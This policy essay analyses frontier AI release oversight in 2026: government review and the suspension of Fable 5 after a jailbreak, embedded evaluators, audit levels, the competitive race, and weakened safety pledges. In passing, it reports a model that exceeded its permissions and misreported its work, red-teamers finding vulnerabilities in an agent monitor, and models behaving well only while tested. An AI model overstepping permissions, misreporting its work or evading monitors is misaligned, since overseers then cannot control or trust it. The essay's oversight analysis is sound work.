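Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order behind the publication ban, on 2 June 2026. It required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that taking part is voluntary. An executive order cannot create new duties for companies unless Congress has already authorized them by law, and this one disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

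A company might cooperate anyway, because it could tell customers that the government had reviewed its model and might expect refusing to cause more trouble than complying. De Mooy thinks this kind of pressure was already shaping releases in the first two months, before any framework existed. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had been approved for access to new models, but nobody had published how they qualified.

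The White House then said it would keep the framework secret, so developers cannot tell in advance whether the government will want to review their models. The government also has not said when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens if the 30 days end before the testers finish.

Some secrecy makes sense, because companies could train their models for a published hacking test, and attackers could learn from it. Following a precedent from encryption controls, De Mooy suggests that the government could publish the abilities that trigger a review but keep the test questions secret. For decades it published the key lengths above which exporters needed a licence, while keeping its methods of assessing products classified.

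### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the Trump administration used a much stronger power, an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). Mythos 5 also went offline.

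The reason was that another company had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier testing. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and American officials had led to the crackdown. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first partners to use Mythos Preview.

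Export controls limit who may receive a sensitive technology abroad, and which foreign nationals may receive it at home. A company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign nationals may have to shut everyone out to comply. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules that make agencies consult the public and let companies challenge them in court, so the government can impose controls quickly and companies have difficulty contesting them.

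The shutdown lasted 19 days. Sexton writes that the administration then lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or describing any changes that had made the model safe. He also objects that the directive came without a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, yet the government treated it very differently. Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War earlier in the year, and Sexton asks whether the administration was punishing the company, though he offers no proof.

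The government's quick action is easier to defend than its failure to explain it. A reliable jailbreak is a good reason to restrict a model at once, but within a few days officials could have told Anthropic what evidence they had and what the company needed to fix, and given the public at least a general reason. Customers such as hospitals and banks had no warning and no way to know when the service would return.

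Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. He wanted the law to limit that power to four named dangers and to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, limits that the June directive did not have.

### Promises and laws

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls and audits for their frontier models. The Accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter note that such promises can gradually change what people expect of a careful company, even one that did not sign. If somebody harmed by a model sued its developer for negligence, a court might ask why the developer had skipped audits that its rivals had accepted.

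The European Union has the strongest written powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

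A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. However, developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission will usually be investigating one that people are already using.

The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. Neither state approves models before release. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei also describes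 it as transparency legislation.

The documents a company prepares for a regulator can differ from the ones it uses to make decisions. The commentator thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer will prepare one submission for the regulator and another "for real" if it has to. A regulator could test for this by requesting the documents from an actual release decision and checking which framework they cite.

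### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation and said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. Yet in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*.

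The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators at work, which would make staff less likely to speak freely. Another was barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would leave few people able to compare companies. Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

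Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

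METR's first work on frontier models, in 2023, was far more limited. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the group tested GPT-4 and an early Claude under confidentiality agreements, and that those tests should not be considered audits. Access had already improved before October. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, begun in February, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

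Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. The middle tier gives them more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so it still needs permission to publish on one of the dangers that might kill the most people. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

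Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it. Withholding these details matters because a model's architecture can affect safety. For example, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make monitoring much less reliable.

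thezvi concludes that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, even though he thinks they are doing good things by letting evaluators in. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study support him, as do OpenAI's apparent limits on which assessors may talk to staff. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about what evaluators could not see. Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to be able to study models' internal workings as well, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it lasts.

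Money is less of a problem for METR than for most auditors. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*. Its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, roughly seven times the American testing centre's yearly budget. But METR is still not fully independent, because Anthropic chose it and could decline to renew the arrangement.

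Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiner or ask one to leave, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. Despite those powers, embedded examiners can become too sympathetic to the people they see every day. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009 and heard from staff that examiners had grown deferential to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but the evaluators would have to keep learning new systems.

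Embedding outside evaluators in a company can reveal faults that they could not find from outside. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR cannot delay a release. If its staff discovered something alarming the night before an Anthropic launch, they could tell the company and later the public, but Anthropic could still release the model.

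### Four levels of assurance

"Independently evaluated" can mean that outsiders spent a week using a chatbot or months working inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to distinguish such cases by how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess individual systems. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best level achieved in practice by January 2026, and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Auditors take even less on trust at the higher levels, and at AAL-4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

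Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. To rule out deception, an auditor might have to prove that the model it tested was the same one customers were using, and that the company had not hidden another training run. Both proofs would require secure records of what the company's computers had done, so Brundage and colleagues call for more research before anyone promises audits at these levels.

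METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because its staff can inspect internal systems instead of relying on answers to their questions. A reviewer should also check what an audit covered, because a deep audit of one danger provides no assurance about the others. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover social harms such as addiction, as well as misuse, faulty behaviour and theft.

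Their proposal also addresses auditors' incentives. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body, like the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo. They therefore have an interest in demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what access an evaluator needs.

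### Proposals to require approval

An audit can show that a model is dangerous without preventing its release. Amodei wants frontier models to face tests like those the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft. A government agency or a licensed private body would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

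In November he set out five principles for such a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises. They are risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally; independent testing, with a government power to block; embedded evaluators; a waiting period before new models help build their successors; and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. States could set stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued.

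Sexton also wants Congress to make a review compulsory, carried out by either the testing centre or private *independent verification organisations*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes the second option. Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill would not require anyone to decide before release whether the model was safe enough. A verifier that only had doubts would have no duty to stop it.

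Some critics think even compulsory approval is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports audits but doubts that they will be backed by any enforcement, and asks who would judge whether a risk report was good enough. Approval works only if regulators know which models to reject, so a law would need to set a limit on risk as well as create an agency.

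### Capacity and deadlines

The testing centre could not do this job today. Its annual budget is $10 million according to the Associated Press, or $15 million according to Sexton, and it has no permanent director. The FAA comparison is also discouraging, because the agency took about five years to certify the 737 MAX and let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Sexton proposes giving the centre at least $100 million a year, and licensed verifiers could add more staff. But governments would have to compete for specialists with companies that can pay far more.

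A shortage of reviewers becomes dangerous when reviews have a deadline. De Mooy wants a model to go ahead automatically when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would stop officials from holding a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But if an agency had two teams and each needed 30 days per model, it could review about 24 models a year. If companies submitted 36, a third would be released without a full review, and that share would grow as companies submitted more.

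A deadline can also make reviewers careless. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. Staff at the agency disputed their data.

The same regulator offers a way to limit the damage. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the regulator orders a hold. Silence can count as permission at that point because a first trial exposes only a few dozen people. The company needs explicit approval to sell the drug. An AI law could work the same way. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could give the model to a small group of vetted users but would still need approval for a general release. This exception should not cover a model that might escape its developer's control, since limiting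 the number of users gives little protection against that.

### Politics, incumbents and foreign rivals

The Fable 5 case is the best argument against giving a government more power over releases. A president could use an approval system to punish a company that criticised him or reward one that supported him. In April the White House removed the centre's director, who had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the company's feud with the administration was the reason.

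Sexton replies that the government already has a veto, and that a law could restrain it. The June suspension supports this, because officials needed no new statute to shut the models down. De Mooy would limit officials to a short list of decisions, each with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. Private verifiers would somewhat reduce politicians' influence over the evidence, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still make the final decision. A better design would let the testers publish their findings before the Secretary acts, so everyone could see whether the Secretary ignored them.

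Private verifiers have a different weakness: the companies they assess would pay them. Congress could instead charge every large developer a levy and have the testing centre assign the verifiers, so a company could not replace a strict one.

Large companies may also benefit from rules that small ones cannot afford. A review costing $5 million would take a quarter of a start-up's $20 million revenue, but only 0.01% of a large developer's $50 billion. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, warn that without start-ups "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market". They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, but the concern is reasonable, especially when the head of a leading AI company is proposing the rules.

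A high compute threshold would exempt nearly all small companies, since few can afford such large training runs. It would also miss dangerous models that need less computing power. De Mooy therefore suggests using compute only to decide which developers to look at, then testing for dangerous abilities. Some smaller developers would then need a review, and public money could cover the cost.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) adds that rules should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. Compulsory approval meets this standard better than the present voluntary system, in which a careful developer loses weeks to a review that a careless one can skip. But it does not slow companies in countries without such a law.

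The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, have both resisted slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

A review before release would shorten the United States' lead by less than this debate suggests. If the lead over China is six to twelve months, in line with Amodei's estimate, a 30-day review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it. Even that loss would apply only to public access, because the developer could keep training its next model during the review. The waiting period he wants for AI research would slow development, so it would shorten the lead more. He argues that the American lead is large enough for reasonable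 precautions, and that limits on selling advanced chips to China can help preserve it.

The harder problem is that American officials cannot control models built in other countries by requiring approval. Sexton's rule would cover any developer releasing a frontier model in the United States, but officials could do little about weights a foreign company had already put online. The rule would therefore protect people mainly while the most dangerous models came from companies that needed American permission.

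## Keeping to the rules under competition

A developer can believe that holding back a model is right and still release it, because if it holds back while its rivals go ahead, it loses customers and the world may be no safer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

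### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that still needs safety work. The market is worth 10 points. If both wait or both release now, they share it equally, but a company that releases alone takes 9 points and leaves the other with 1. Each company also loses an average of 3 points for every early release, by either company, because the release could lead to an accident that would bring lawsuits, stricter laws and lost trust for the whole industry.

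| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| A releases | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B holds, A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by holding. If B releases, A gets −1 by releasing and −2 by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get −1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

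It arises because A gains 4 points of the market by releasing and bears only 3 points of the expected damage. A ignores the damage to B, and the table leaves out harm that an accident might do to anyone else. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may think it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should be the one to keep going.

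Safeguards can also slow a company down directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for training.

### Penalties and verification

A penalty removes the dilemma if it takes more than 1 point from a company on average, because A gains only 1 point by releasing instead of holding. The fine must exceed 2 points if a regulator catches half of all early releases, and 10 points if it catches one in ten.

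Verification can work without a fine if the other company can respond. Suppose the hold lasts 12 months, the points build up evenly over the year, and B promises to hold only as long as A does. If A releases at the start and B follows after *m* months, A's total for the year is

6 × *m*/12 − 1 × (12 − *m*)/12

*m* must be above about 10.3 for this to exceed the 5 points A would get by holding. A therefore gains from cheating only if B takes more than ten months to notice and respond.

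B would notice a public release on the first day, but A could train a model or use it internally for months without B knowing. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace. The calculation also assumes that A's advantage ends when B responds. If A has used its head start to build a much better model, B's response may come too late.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause between two countries. In the main example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. After two years, the trailing country would catch up in less than six months.

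The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The model's inputs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. But in the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which suggests that close rivals have the least time.

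American companies that want to keep to the rules together also face a legal problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and notify other developers, who would pause related work until adequate safeguards exist. Felstead warns that a court might treat such a formal agreement as competitors conspiring to restrict output, which American antitrust law normally forbids whatever the reason. The notifications, checks and penalties that would make the agreement effective would also help prove that it existed.

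He thinks it would be easier to defend a version in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. A law requiring every developer to stop at a set threshold would largely remove the problem and could also provide the penalty. OpenAI also prefers rules made by governments, and says "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

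### Where the table misleads

Whether companies face a dilemma depends on how likely they think a disaster is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game for studying AI races, in which a company moves forward 1.5 steps a round if it develops unsafely and 1 step if it develops safely. Before counting the risk of disaster, each company expects 68 points if both always choose unsafe development and 59 if both stay safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates that both do better by staying safe only if constant unsafe development carries a risk of disaster above about 13 per cent. An executive who puts the risk at 5 per cent would see no reason to want an agreement.

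The companies may also be in a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather both hold than release alone. Suppose releasing alone is worth 4 points instead of 6, because customers blame the only company that took the risk. A then gains most by holding if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to hold, so it needs reassurance that B will hold more than the threat of a fine. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites researchers who see the race between countries this way, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI.

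The table assumes the companies are evenly matched, but a company that is ahead can more easily wait, while one that is behind may cut corners to catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification could make this worse, because a developer that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system first. It recommends combining verification with a way to share the winnings, so that coming second is less damaging.

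According to the table, no company will hold alone either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. One explanation is that an early release would have harmed them more than it helped them. In the table, A would hold whatever B did if the harm from its own release took more than 4 points off its payoff. This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work would have harmed OpenAI's own customers. Competition is likely to be a bigger problem when the people in danger are mostly not customers, such as the victims of a biological attack.

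Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". When new employees joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also has to race on capability to stay ahead, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he doubts that getting rivals to copy them is worth a faster race.

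### How companies have changed their rules

A company can rewrite a promise that it finds too burdensome. Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Keeping that promise would have meant setting the ASL-4 standard before the company had a model that needed to meet it.

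Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says the company's policy by then described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company also said it could not change its rules at will, since the board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

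Obsolete replied that the main list of changes did not mention dropping the promise, and that readers could find the change only in a marked-up copy of the policy. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it is less convincing as evidence that Anthropic changed the rule to release this model, because the revision came seven months earlier.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

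In an essay that June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change which company led without giving society a better way to decide. It added that letting the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe" (quoted in Felstead). It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In the table's terms, Anthropic had moved from promising to hold whatever B did to expecting to hold if B held.

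The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called such changes a "moving goalpost". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The critics have a strong argument. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise that lapses under competition fails when people most need it. Anthropic could answer that a promise it no longer expects to keep misleads the public. That is a good reason to withdraw the promise, but withdrawing it leaves outsiders with less to rely on.

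Anthropic's newer commitments are also easier to abandon. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. He presented the company's delay and its 14-day wait as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

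Some frameworks let developers take their competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, subject to the conditions described earlier. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

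The companies reason that a safeguard may achieve little if attackers can use a rival's model instead, while honest customers still have to put up with the safeguard. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its own standards can fall. If two companies had the same clause, neither could weaken its safeguards below the other's level, but the least careful company in the industry would still determine how far the rest could weaken theirs.

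The argument for these clauses also applies only to misuse. If OpenAI's model breaks into other people's computers, the harm is no smaller because a rival's model does the same. A company could therefore keep such a clause for misuse filters but not for safeguards against unauthorised action by the model.

### Challenger and the habit of making exceptions

A company can leave a rule in place and still weaken it by granting exceptions until they seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

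Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several earlier flights, hot gas had caused damage to the rings that the design did not allow for. But each of those shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted some damage. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

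On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the rings might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, whereas NASA had once needed to show that a launch was safe.

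The records supported the engineers more strongly than they realised. All four earlier flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had suffered damage to the rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. The pattern was hard to see that evening because the discussion concentrated on the flights with damage. The shuttle's 24 successful missions were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, since by the 3/*n* rule they were compatible with a disaster on as many as one flight in eight.

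Barkett and colleagues think AI companies face the same pressures. A developer might skip a slow test because the last model passed it, see no harm after the release, and skip it again for the next model. Information can also fail to reach whoever makes the decision, as it did at NASA, if the safety team and the managers planning the release work separately.

The comparison has limits. Barkett and colleagues studied Challenger and two other disasters, so they can show how exceptions lead to an accident but not how often they do. Many organisations make exceptions for years without harming anyone, and some exceptions are justified.

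A developer can keep exceptions visible by giving each one a written reason and an expiry date, and by sending a second request for the same exception to someone more senior. Under this rule, senior NASA officials would have learned about the O-rings by the second waiver. Barkett and colleagues also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release.

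### Signs of a working checkpoint

An outsider who cannot attend the reviews can still look for signs that they affect what the company does.

| What to examine | Suggests a working checkpoint | Suggests a ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Some decisions change, and the record explains why | Reviewers object, but nothing changes |
| Holds | The company has used one, or observers have watched a drill | The company only describes its power to hold |
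| Time | Reviewers finish their agreed work before the next step | Reviews get shorter and leave more questions open |
| Deadlines | The release waits for the review | The safety report comes out after the release |
| Rules | Changes apply from the next model | Changes make a pending decision easier |

To interpret the number of decisions that change after a challenge, readers also need the number of challenges. Suppose a company reports 25 serious challenges in a year and no changed decisions. If each challenge had a 10 per cent chance of changing the decision, the chance of no changes would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent. The company might have made 25 sound decisions, but an outsider would have good reason to ask for the records. A company could also inflate the number of changed decisions by proposing something extreme and then accepting an easy correction.

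A company's decision to hold back a model is stronger evidence that it will keep to its rules if it expected to lose revenue or its lead by waiting. Holding back a model that few customers wanted, or that was late anyway, would be weak evidence of what the company would do with a valuable one. Outsiders can ask how much the company expected to lose, and whether it set the conditions for ending the hold before it knew the results.

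Falling review times are a warning sign. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Automation might explain part of such a fall, so outsiders also need to know what the reviewers left unfinished. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term *review debt* for cases where a company trains or releases a new model before it has properly assessed the problems it found in the last one.

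They would have an independent supervisor measure the times they want published for building and checking, with each stage of building timed separately so the company could not start counting late. Someone outside the company would also decide what counts as a complete review before the review began. Even then, the length of a review would not be a reliable measure of its quality.

If a release date slips because reviewers need more time, the checkpoint is probably working. A safety report completed after the release is a bad sign, because it could not have influenced the decision. In 2025 Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model, according to Obsolete. The review may have been finished before the release, but outsiders could not tell at the time.

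Delays in setting up oversight also matter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months later, Obsolete found only four directors in total listed on the company's website.

Anthropic updated its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the update narrowed the required protection against theft of the model's weights by employees who already had access to systems handling them. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, but the change made the new standard easier to meet just as the company needed to meet it.

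OpenAI had more excuse for rewriting its framework just before it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, because the old version did not specify safeguards for that level. A company can avoid suspicion by applying looser rules only starting with its next model. If it cannot wait, it could publish the old and new wording together and say whether the current model would have passed under the old rule.

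### The December 2025 study of safety frameworks

Two organisations have tried to score the companies systematically. In a study published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions, including whether it has a protocol for go/no-go decisions and a committee responsible for risk.

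Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

Governance had the largest gap between the median score (20 per cent) and the best available practice (75 per cent). Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

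The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. Stelling and colleagues accept that AI companies have had much less time to develop their practices than airlines or nuclear operators. They took their criteria from an earlier framework that SaferAI researchers helped write, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose points. The study scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scorers had to use their own judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which scored highest.

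### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and treatment of whistleblowers. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

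| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

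Some of the reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

The index covers test results and reported incidents as well as written policies. But the experts could weight the evidence as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. Small differences can also change a grade, and OpenAI was only 0.02 points short of a C+. The institute also has a position in the debate, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training.

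The index and the SaferAI study both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both assess safety frameworks under the same four headings and rely heavily on what companies disclose. A company that discloses little may score badly even if its safety reviews are good.

Published documents also cannot show whether a company follows its rules when nobody is watching. OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment in the index, partly because of its broad tests and work with outside testers. But when the institute stopped collecting evidence, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, no public document mentioned the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers had noticed in May.

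To judge whether a company followed its framework, an evaluator would have to compare the dates of the tests, objections and approvals for an actual release with what the framework required. This requires access to internal records and a framework specific enough for a company to break. Ratings can encourage companies to make more specific promises, but California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which may lead companies to promise less.
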